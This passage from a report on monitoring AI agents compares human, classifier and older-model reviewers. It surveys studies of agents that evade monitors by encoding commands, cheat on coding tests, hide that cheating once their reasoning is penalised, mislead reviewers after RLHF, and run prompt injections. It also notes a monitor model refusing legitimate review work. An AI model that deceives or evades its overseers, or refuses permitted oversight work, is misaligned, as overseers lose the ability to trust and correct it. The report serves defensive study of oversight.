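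Blind debate had the best average across the five monitors, partly because reading more sometimes made judges worse. On tasks where agents exploited flaws in how their work was scored, the agents' own reasoning could mislead the judge. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* similarly found that current monitors in other environments often did better with less information. OpenAI found that readable reasoning helped a lot on average, but an operator should still test each monitor with and without the reasoning before assuming that it helps.

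In blind debate, the judge's verdict can only be as good as the arguments it receives, so an operator also has to consider which models wrote them. If the newest model writes the arguments, the operator still relies on that model, even with an older one as judge.

Other evidence is more favourable to weak monitors. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* reports that weaker monitors could oversee stronger agents when given a better way to organise their reading.

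### Long transcripts

Organisation matters especially when the transcript is long. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models on transcripts of an assistant that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The researchers lengthened the transcripts with irrelevant searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens, and inserted one of four kinds of violation:

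- a payment to an address with one letter changed
- a payment to Olivia, when a file shows that the person the user meant is Jake
- a large forbidden payment split into three smaller ones
- a payment from funds that the user had not allowed for that purpose

Each harmful transcript had a harmless counterpart. Monitors rated every transcript from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and the researchers subtracted the average rating of the harmless transcripts from that of the harmful ones. In the longest transcripts, this difference fell to about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Above 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated the harmless transcripts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Changing the threshold for flagging a transcript cannot fix this, because the ratings no longer separate the two groups.

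Splitting the work into two stages helped. One model call listed the relevant facts from the transcript in neutral terms, and a second judged only that list. The difference then stayed above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts.

But the comparison gave the two-stage method an advantage. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate list-making instruction for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious and was told that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious in themselves. So some of the improvement probably comes from telling the monitor what to look for, which an operator can do only for harms they have thought of.

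Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the seven, gained little on the more complex violations even with a list. As an ordinary monitor, Haiku 4.5 refused to assess all the split-payment transcripts under 40,000 tokens and most of the longer ones, apparently because it misclassified the job as a request to help with money laundering. An operator should treat such a refusal as a missing verdict, not as approval.

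### Supervising a run in progress

A monitor may recognise that something is wrong and still fail to prevent it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. A supervisor model saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one action per run with another, after which the agent continued by itself.

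The simulation could return to exactly the same point, so the researchers also let the agent continue from there with its original action. The difference between the two success rates measures how much the supervisor's change helped. The supervisors watched 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded, without knowing which were which.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs | Gain in failing runs, percentage points | Tokens written per check |
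|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 | 1,008 |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so they differed mainly in whether their interventions helped. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was statistically tied with the best supervisor. GPT-6.1 Sol gained the least, although it was among the best when it was shown a complete run and told that the run had failed. In that setting, its corrections gained 45.2 points.

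GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then make the same mistake later, after GPT-6.1 Sol had used its one intervention. An operator who chose a monitor by how well it explains past incidents could easily pick the wrong one for blocking actions.

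The two best supervisors also wrote by far the most at each check. This fits OpenAI's finding that extra computation helps monitors, although five models are too few to show that writing more caused the better results. When Canale and Soulis let Claude Haiku 5.5 reason at greater length about completed runs, its gain rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points. GPT-6.1 Sol improved far less with extra effort, and its improvement could be due to chance.

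DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also one of the agents, and about two thirds of the failing runs were its own. It could evidently correct many mistakes made by a copy of itself. This supports using copies to catch honest mistakes, but it is not evidence that a copy would report deliberate sabotage.

The agents were small models and none of them was trying to hide anything, so the study does not test a weak monitor against a strong agent. The runs were also fairly short, averaging about 14,000 tokens in the form shown to the reviewing models. Yang and colleagues found the worst failures in transcripts more than three times as long.

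### Misconduct that an older model can see

An older model should be able to recognise an action that clearly breaks a rule it has been given. OpenAI's monitor found agents trying to upload files to the public internet and encoding commands to get around monitors. Recognising an upload does not take a frontier model, and a monitor can report that an agent encoded a command without a good reason even if it can't decode the command.

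An older model can recognise fairly sophisticated sabotage if the agent describes it in readable reasoning. If signs of sabotage are scattered through a long transcript, a moderately capable older model may still find them when the operator divides the work and specifies what evidence to collect.

Harm from poor-quality work is much harder for an older model to see. An agent might design an experiment that can't detect the effect it is meant to measure, or choose a training method it knows is worse. Each command is permitted and looks like normal work. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to know roughly what a competent researcher would have done, which takes skill close to the agent's own. The same applies when an agent only seems to complete its task and the false solution looks right to a weaker model.

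When a monitor misses a planted example of sabotage, operators can test whether the problem was attention or skill by showing it only the relevant lines and asking again. If it now flags the sabotage, shorter excerpts or more reasoning may be enough. If it still approves, operators need a more capable reviewer or access to reasoning that explains the agent's actions.

This also bears on the dispute over OpenAI's monitor. An older model could probably have seen many of the plainly forbidden actions it caught. The newest model adds most when sabotage is too subtle for older models to recognise, but in those cases the older models also can't check whether the newest one is reporting honestly.

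## Can the overseen agent mislead each kind of reviewer?

A monitor that approves a flawed program because it can't follow the code has made an honest error. If the agent made the error more likely, for example by describing the flaw as a routine fix, the error is induced. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because training can favour whatever gets past reviewers.

A reviewer's average accuracy mostly reflects the errors it makes when no agent is exploiting its weaknesses. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of harmful action, and a reviewer catches 99% of nine kinds but only 9% of the tenth. Its average catch rate is 90%, the same as that of the reviewer in the running example. If an agent does harm by accident, the reviewer will catch about 90% of its harmful actions, because they will be spread over all ten kinds. The reviewer will catch only 9% if the agent has come to use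 only the tenth kind. A test that covers all ten kinds equally would put the reviewer's catch rate at 90% whichever agent it oversees.

An operator can measure induced error by showing a reviewer the same cases with and without the agent's explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 14 AI models that judged answers to questions about images. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, with or without a plausible explanation supporting the answer. The table converts the average rates into numbers of answers.

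| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 96 | 41 | 29 |
| Correct answers accepted, of 84 | 64 | 73 |
| All answers judged correctly, of 180 | 105 | 102 |

The explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The judges rejected about 30% fewer wrong answers but also accepted more correct ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

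Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (*d*′) from its reluctance to accept an answer (*c*). If *W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

*d*′ = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*) and *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. With the average rates from the experiment, *d*′ hardly changes, going from 0.54 to 0.61, while *c* drops from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges could still tell right from wrong about as well as before, but they needed less evidence to accept an answer.

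In a company where only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same change would look like an improvement. The reviewer would block fewer harmless actions, its overall accuracy would rise, and staff would have fewer alarms to check. The extra missed sabotage would barely affect these figures.

### Persuading people

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive in writing than the best human persuaders they could recruit. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI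 about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

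In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

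Limiting how much an agent can write to its reviewer could reduce its influence on the reviewer. But an agent that writes no more and no faster than a debater might still be as persuasive as a coached debater.

The AI's effect on participants' opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again, a median of ten months later. This is reassuring about politics but doesn't help much with review, because an agent trying to get a database deleted needs the reviewer to agree only once.

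### From the public to a trained reviewer

Persuading the public is different from deceiving a trained reviewer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that misaligned systems could influence the people who audit them, but didn't test it. Their participants took online surveys for pay, had no training in spotting deception, and discussed policies on which reasonable people might change their minds. A reviewer of an agent usually has to settle a question of fact, such as whether a command sends customer records outside the company, and can check by inspecting the command and its destination.

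A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale usually leaves someone close to where they started. Still, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to human persuaders.

In other ways, a reviewer may be easier to mislead than a survey participant. Approval fatigue makes reviewers inattentive, and they give many prompts only a few seconds of thought. A reviewer who doesn't understand the agent's work can't check its claims any better than the participants could. Operators would learn more from an experiment in which security staff review real commands and the agent is sometimes allowed to explain itself than from more studies of political conversations.

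### Training that rewards approval

A model can become more convincing without being told to persuade anyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This risks teaching the model to produce outputs that look right to people even when they are wrong.

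Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the RLHF training.

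| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after the training and tested them a little more, so they hadn't become careless. Because those programs were harder to read, the students relied on simple tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed.

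For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too little human data, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human feedback. They chose this reward after finding that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and longer time limits might have helped the evaluators. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. A company that trained its agent on whether users approve its actions would reward any habit that gets approval, including habits that make harmful actions look routine.

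The best protection against this is to reward results that somebody has checked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actually being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

Another protection is to show reviewers the case against the agent's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 people judged an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Without an explanation, participants accepted 61% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, these figures were 75% and 58%. With arguments for and against it, they were 68% and 47%. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences on wrong answers could be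 due to chance.

Something other than the agent should write the opposing argument, since a misaligned agent could write a weak one. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a separate model that watches the conversation and helps the person resist manipulation. The operator would then need a reason to trust that model too.

### Inputs that a classifier misjudges

A narrow classifier doesn't evaluate arguments, so an agent can't persuade it with reasons. An explanation might still change a linear probe's score by changing the activations that the probe takes as input. The weakness of a narrow classifier is that it gives some harmful inputs a low score, and an attacker can search for them. The Gemini probes did little to prevent this.

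A classifier doesn't tire because its weights are fixed, but this also makes its errors repeatable. If three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same action 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one classifier with the same threshold always agree, so all three will miss the same action 10% of the time. If an agent at one company finds an input that gets past the classifier, the same input will work at every other company that runs it. A probe reads only the model it was trained on, so its weakness spreads to wherever the two are deployed together.

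An agent can learn something from every refusal about what the reviewer will block. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and lets it try something else, which is sensible when the agent has made an honest mistake. But if each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an agent with three attempts would succeed 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). For the most serious actions, it would be safer to alert a person after one refusal and withhold the reason for the refusal from the agent.

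Operators can also keep the classifier's weights and scores private, use different classifiers in different places, and retrain them when someone finds a weakness. Keeping the classifiers' verdicts out of the agent's training reward matters just as much.

Testing a probe only on planted errors can make it look more reliable than it is. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that earlier researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. The probe had identified those programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. On a model that had learned to write convincing but wrong programs, even an improved version of the probe did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent represented its own behaviour as unhelpful, while the other model had only learned what gets approved. An operator should therefore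 also test a probe on errors that arose in ordinary training.

### Why older models share both weaknesses

An older model reads language, so arguments can sway it much as they sway people. Its weights are also fixed and many operators may run them, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the eight open models used as judges were fairly small, and their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points when they saw an explanation. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. It rose for the other two, by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, depending on the kind of explanation. This suggests that the models operators are most willing to trust may also be the easiest to mislead, though the experiment compared small models with large ones, not old models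 with new ones.

Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for generic text that gave no support for the answer. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques were no more effective than plain ones, so a filter for manipulative language would probably miss many misleading explanations. Telling the judges to be cautious, or to solve the question themselves first, helped some models but not others.

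These questions were about images, and a written explanation may be unusually persuasive when the evidence against it is in a picture. But a similar failure has occurred with text alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI system that checked criticisms of scientific papers. In 13 cases, it accepted a criticism that both human experts had rejected, apparently because the criticism used precise technical language. Other AI systems had written ten of the 13 criticisms.

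General models can also mistake text they are reading for instructions. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 such scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the result provides very little evidence about the reviewer.

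The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated review switched on, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI has since updated the review system. These attacks came from outsiders rather than the agent, but a misaligned agent could also put instructions to the reviewer in its own text.

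### Limiting what the reviewer sees

The main protection is to keep persuasive text away from the reviewer. The check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. The agent could argue in an explanation that the user had implicitly approved an action, and a tool result could contain a hidden instruction. The check can recognise an upload of passwords to an unknown server without receiving the web page that prompted it.

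When Anthropic included the agent's explanations and the tool results, the check did worse on real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the drop, and there were only 52 of these cases. It suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its action, so leaving out the explanations and tool results may help partly by shortening the transcript. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the explanations and tool results, the check missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

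The restriction also hides where the agent got the details it acts on. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the check can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepted this loss to protect against hidden instructions.

The agent writes much of what even this restricted check reads, since it chooses every command. It can also mislead the reviewer by delegating part of a task to a second agent, because its instructions then take the place of the user's messages and whatever it asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews the task when the agent delegates it, and the second agent's actions before their results go back to the first.

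Human reviewers need a different version of this protection, because they often can't learn enough from a bare command. Ordinary software could show them which files the command would change and where it would send data, so they wouldn't have to rely on the agent's description alone.

### Reasoning as evidence

Withholding the agent's text can make monitors less effective, since evidence shows that they usually do better when they can read the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this result for GPT-4o monitoring a more advanced model during training. The more advanced model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat on a coding test.

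The purpose of the text may account for these findings. A model writes an explanation to convince a reader, but it may write its reasoning only to solve the task. Reasoning is useful evidence as long as the agent has no incentive to shape it for the monitor.

OpenAI tested the effect of such an incentive by reducing the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent then cheated less often, but the monitor caught almost none of the cheating that remained. This monitor could read only the agent's reasoning, and some of the cheating would have been visible in its changes to the code.

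A sensible compromise is to let the agent's reasoning count against an action but never in its favour. One check would judge the commands without seeing the reasoning, another would read the reasoning for signs of bad intent, and the system would block the action if either check flagged it. A persuasive argument could then never overturn a block by the commands-only check, although the extra check would add some false alarms. Anthropic likewise regards its check and the monitoring of reasoning as complementary.

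### Outside testing of Anthropic's check

In August 2026 Anthropic published results from a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts to steal data, into records of real coding sessions. It then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had got past the check.

Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This is compatible with hiding the agent's explanations, because the added facts about the environment don't depend on the agent's account of it. An agent that can change the environment could still influence some of these facts.

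Apollo tested the hardened check on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the original version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen set also started at 12%, its new miss rate would be about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%), so the improvement probably doesn't come only from the attacks that Anthropic had studied.

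The 7% applies only to these synthetic attacks, which were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agents to do unprompted. Anthropic doesn't report whether the hardened check also raised more false alarms. The 7% figure also doesn't measure how the check would do against an attacker who studied the new version and adapted. Such an attacker better represents an agent that keeps trying to get past its reviewer.

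METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, even with the monitoring then in place.

| Reviewer | How an agent could mislead it | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Convincing explanations, more claims than anyone can check, and outputs shaped by training on approval | Facts from a source other than the agent, limits on how much the agent writes, opposing arguments, and training on checked results |
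| Narrow classifier | Inputs that it misjudges, which then work wherever the same classifier runs | Private weights and scores, few attempts, different classifiers in different places, and no use of its verdicts as a training reward |
| Older model | Arguments, technical language and instructions in what it reads, as well as inputs that mislead every copy | No access to the agent's explanations or tool results, context from outside the agent, and tests with and without explanations |

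## What does each kind of review cost?

Protecting a reviewer from a misleading agent takes extra checks, and somebody has to pay for them. The cost of any reviewer has four parts: the judgements themselves, the delay while work waits for a verdict, the work that false alarms cause, and building and checking the reviewer. For one day,

cost = *N*(*p* + *w* + *fa*) + *k*

Here *N* is the number of actions, *p* is the price of one judgement, *w* is the cost of waiting for it, *f* is the false alarm rate, *a* is the cost of investigating an alarm, and *k* is the day's share of the building and checking costs. The formula applies *f* to every action because nearly all of them are harmless.

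The largest expense in human review is the judgements themselves. A probe's judgements cost almost nothing, so nearly all of its expense comes from false alarms and labelled examples. With an older model, false alarms usually cost more than the judgements. If the model reasons before every action while a user waits, the delay can be a bigger drawback than either expense.

### The price of a judgement

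If people reviewed all 1,000,000 daily actions in the running example and spent 30 seconds on each, they would need about 8,300 hours a day, or 1,040 people on eight-hour shifts. At an assumed $60 an hour, this would cost $500,000 a day, or 50 cents an action. At half the wage and half the time per action, it would still cost $125,000 a day.

A model that reads 2,000 tokens for each action reads 2 billion a day, which costs $2,000 if the price is $1 per million tokens. *TraceBench* (2026) lists real prices both above and below that. Providers charge several times more for the tokens a model writes, which adds little to the cost of a one-word verdict but a lot if the monitor reasons first. In *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B reviewed agents' actions and wrote an average of 1,823 tokens per review in a sample of 24. The last column of the table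 includes the cost of writing that many tokens for each action.

| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Daily cost, one-word verdicts | Daily cost, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | $10,000 | $55,600 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $10,000 | $64,700 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $12 | $4,000 | $25,900 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 / $1.20 | $600 | $2,800 |

The most expensive alternative to human review costs about an eighth as much. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations that the agent has already computed.

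The assumed 2,000 tokens is roughly what the monitor in *The Agent Knew* read for each action, but those tasks were short. On longer tasks, the cost depends on how often the monitor rereads the transcript. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared several approaches, including a monitor that sees only the agent's latest message and one that rereads the whole conversation at every message.

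Suppose a task has 100 actions and each adds 500 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that reads the transcript once, at the end, reads 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole transcript after each action reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 2.5 million. At $5 per million tokens, monitoring 10,000 such tasks a day would cost $2,500 a day with a single reading and about $126,000 with rereading. Providers discount text that a model has recently processed, and the 90% discount for Claude Opus 4.6 would reduce the cost of rereading to about $15,000.

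Monitoring can also take much more computation than running the agent. Kramár and colleagues warn that a monitor as capable as the agent could double the total cost. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, the monitor used between 4 and 64 times as much computation as the agent's turn, even assuming it never reprocessed old text. It handled 7 to 16 times as many tokens as the agent, mainly because it read the history and then reasoned about it.

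### Are older models cheaper?

People often assume that older models are cheap reviewers as well as safe ones. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of the cost. It describes a program that designs teams of AI agents and uses a monitor to find faults in records of the agents' actions. People labelled 100 of these records for nine kinds of fault, such as needlessly repeating a step or losing earlier information. The researchers compared the resulting 900 yes-or-no labels with the verdicts of four models.

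| Monitor | Accuracy | Mistakes, of 900 | Cost for 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | 46 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 32 | $4.89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 96.6% | 31 | $3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 34 | $0.17 |

Price depends on more than a model's age. GPT-4o-mini is the oldest of the four models, but DeepSeek-V3.2 cost about half as much and made fewer mistakes. GPT-5.4 cost 29 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 and made two fewer mistakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

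The accuracy figures may make all four models look better at catching faults than they are, because overall accuracy tends to be high when faults are rare. Suppose 99 of the 900 labels, or 11%, recorded a fault. This may be close to the true share, since a random monitor reported faults at that rate in another of Yue and colleagues' experiments. A monitor that never reported anything would then be 89% accurate. GPT-4o-mini made 46 mistakes, so it would have caught anywhere from 53 of the 99 faults, if every mistake was a miss, to all 99, if every mistake was a false alarm. DeepSeek would have caught between 66% and 100%, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which model catches more.

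For a similar reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are real. F1 depends on how common harmful cases are, and misuse is much rarer in real use than in a benchmark.

The faults in the *AutoRAS* test were also ordinary failures on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. The results are useful for comparing prices, but they provide little evidence about which model would catch sabotage.

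One commenter on OpenAI's post about monitoring its coding agents also doubted that older models are cheaper. The commenter gave no prices but wrote that GPT-5 models are among the cheapest per token that OpenAI has made, that GPT-4 is definitely more expensive, and that GPT-3.5 might be cheaper. A newer model can still cost more per review if it writes a lot of reasoning, but operators can turn the reasoning off.

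Newer models can be cheaper to run, partly because many of them use only some of their weights for each token. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, two of the open models in *The Agent Knew*, have about 26 billion and 27 billion weights respectively. Gemma uses 3.8 billion of them per token and Qwen uses 25.6 billion, so Gemma needs about a seventh of the computation per token.

Operators may also have to run an old model themselves once its developer withdraws it. Qwen3.8 took about 3.2 seconds of processor time per review on an H100, a common AI chip, when it handled 24 reviews at once. At that rate, a million reviews a day would keep about 37 chips running constantly, and the operator would need more for peak hours. An older model may therefore be no cheaper, so the case for using one has to rest on trust.

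### The work caused by false alarms

Investigating an alarm takes longer than approving a prompt. Suppose it takes a security worker five minutes, which costs $5 at $60 an hour. The reviewer in the running example raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, so investigating them costs $50,000, 25 times the $2,000 for tokens. A probe with the same error rates would cause the same $50,000 of work. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would cut this to $500.

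False alarms cost more than judgements whenever *f* is greater than *p*/*a*. If a judgement costs 0.2 cents, that threshold is only 0.04%. The monitor with the cheapest judgements may therefore cost more overall. With one-word verdicts, replacing MiniMax M2.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost an extra $9,400 a day. The switch would pay for itself if it prevented 1,880 false alarms a day, which means lowering the false alarm rate by about 0.19 percentage points.

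Operators often have to work backwards from the number of alarms their staff can handle. Pramod and colleagues treat this capacity as a fixed limit, allowing false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, and compare how much harm monitors catch within it. If a monitor wrongly flagged 10% of single actions in the running example, staff would spend about 8,300 hours a day on the alarms, the same time they would need to read every action. If it wrongly flagged 10% of tasks with 100 actions each, there would be 1,000 alarms and about 83 hours of work a day, although each alarm would probably take longer to resolve than one about a single action.

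Some false alarms never reach a person. When Claude Code sends a refusal back to the agent, a false alarm uses little more than some extra tokens.

### Delay

A check before every action has to finish within seconds, because a task can involve hundreds of actions. The monitor in *The Agent Knew* took 33 seconds per review, and one review in ten took more than 55 seconds. The agents themselves needed only about 6 to 30 seconds per turn. At 33 seconds each, reviews would add 55 minutes to a task with 100 actions.

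That is no faster than the person in the running example, who takes 30 seconds. But operators can run many copies of a model at once, at any hour, while a person has to notice the request before the 30 seconds start. OpenAI sends the more serious alerts about its internal coding agents to people within 30 minutes. This is quick for an investigation after the fact, but an agent that waited 30 minutes before each of 100 actions would spend 50 hours waiting.

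If users sat idle during every 33-second review, the company would lose about 9,200 hours a day, worth $550,000 at the same wage. That is more than it would pay human reviewers to check every action. Most users would do something else in the meantime, so the real loss should be much smaller. Two safety checks in a log that Yue and colleagues published took only 2.7 and 3.1 seconds. At three seconds per action, the company would lose $50,000 a day even if users sat idle during every check.

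Probes avoid nearly all of this delay. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe took less than 20 millionths of a second to score an action, or up to a tenth of a second if the operator had to run the model again to obtain the activations. *MCAIR* (2026), which describes another system that monitors agents through their activations, reports less than 200 millionths of a second per scored model call. That figure excludes the time to move the activations from the graphics processor to the ordinary processor that scores them.

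A slower review doesn't always improve accuracy much. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for ransomware, which is software that locks people's files so that attackers can demand payment. Adding a language-model reviewer raised the average decision time from 0.11 to 6.6 seconds, although the reviewer looked at only 31% of cases. Those cases therefore took about 21 seconds longer on average. The detector's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, rose by only 0.004.

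### Building and checking the reviewer

An operator can measure a reviewer's error rates only by testing it on cases with known answers, and people usually have to supply at least some of those answers. The models in the *AutoRAS* comparison cost between $0.17 and $4.89 to run. If a person needed ten minutes to label each of the 100 records, the labels would cost about $1,000, roughly 200 times as much as running the most expensive model.

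*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) illustrates the same gap with AI systems that review scientific papers. The systems billed per use cost $0.34 to $2.41 per paper. These figures leave out the cost of planting errors in the papers and judging whether each review found them.

Proving that a reviewer is very accurate costs much more. Showing that a false alarm rate is as low as 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless examples. Labelling them at 30 seconds each would cost $15,000, but labels made that quickly may contain too many errors for such a precise test. Spending five minutes on each would cost $150,000.

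Measuring the catch rate on naturally occurring harm is harder still. To measure a 90% catch rate to within three percentage points, an operator needs about 384 harmful actions. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, people would have to read about 3.8 million randomly chosen actions to find that many, even if they never missed one. At 30 seconds per action, this would cost $1.9 million. Planted attacks are worth using because they are far cheaper, but they may not resemble what a misaligned agent would do.

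A narrow classifier needs separate labelled examples for training, for choosing its threshold and for the final test. Kramár and colleagues used different prompts in each set and tested their probes on nine kinds of text. Some of this work has to be repeated when the setting changes. Fayyazi and colleagues trained a probe to recognise unauthorised actions, then tested it on agents following instructions hidden in tool outputs. It flagged only 7% to 9% of the resulting actions. After they retrained it on examples from 29 tasks in the new setting, it flagged 88% to 89%, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of harmless actions. The simulated environment could label the examples automatically, but a real company's servers don't record whether the owner intended to authorise each action.

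Models can produce labels cheaply. Yue and colleagues found that model judges agreed well with each other on 50 records, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But two models can agree on the same wrong answer, so the operator still needs people to check at least a sample.

Much of the cost of checking a reviewer is fixed, while the other costs grow with the number of actions. Spread over a year of the running example, a $150,000 test costs about 0.04 cents an action. For a team whose agents take 1,000 actions a day, the same test costs 41 cents an action, almost as much as the 50 cents for human review. One person could read a day of that team's actions in a little over eight hours. A small team that wants an automated reviewer would do better to use one that someone else has already tested, and run a smaller test with its own cases.

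## What is gained by combining humans, classifiers and models?

An operator who uses two reviewers has to decide what happens when they disagree. The system can block an action if either reviewer flags it, or only if both do. Suppose the reviewers have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and make their mistakes independently. If either may block, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it:

miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂

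If both must agree, the system stops a harmful action only when both catch it:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)

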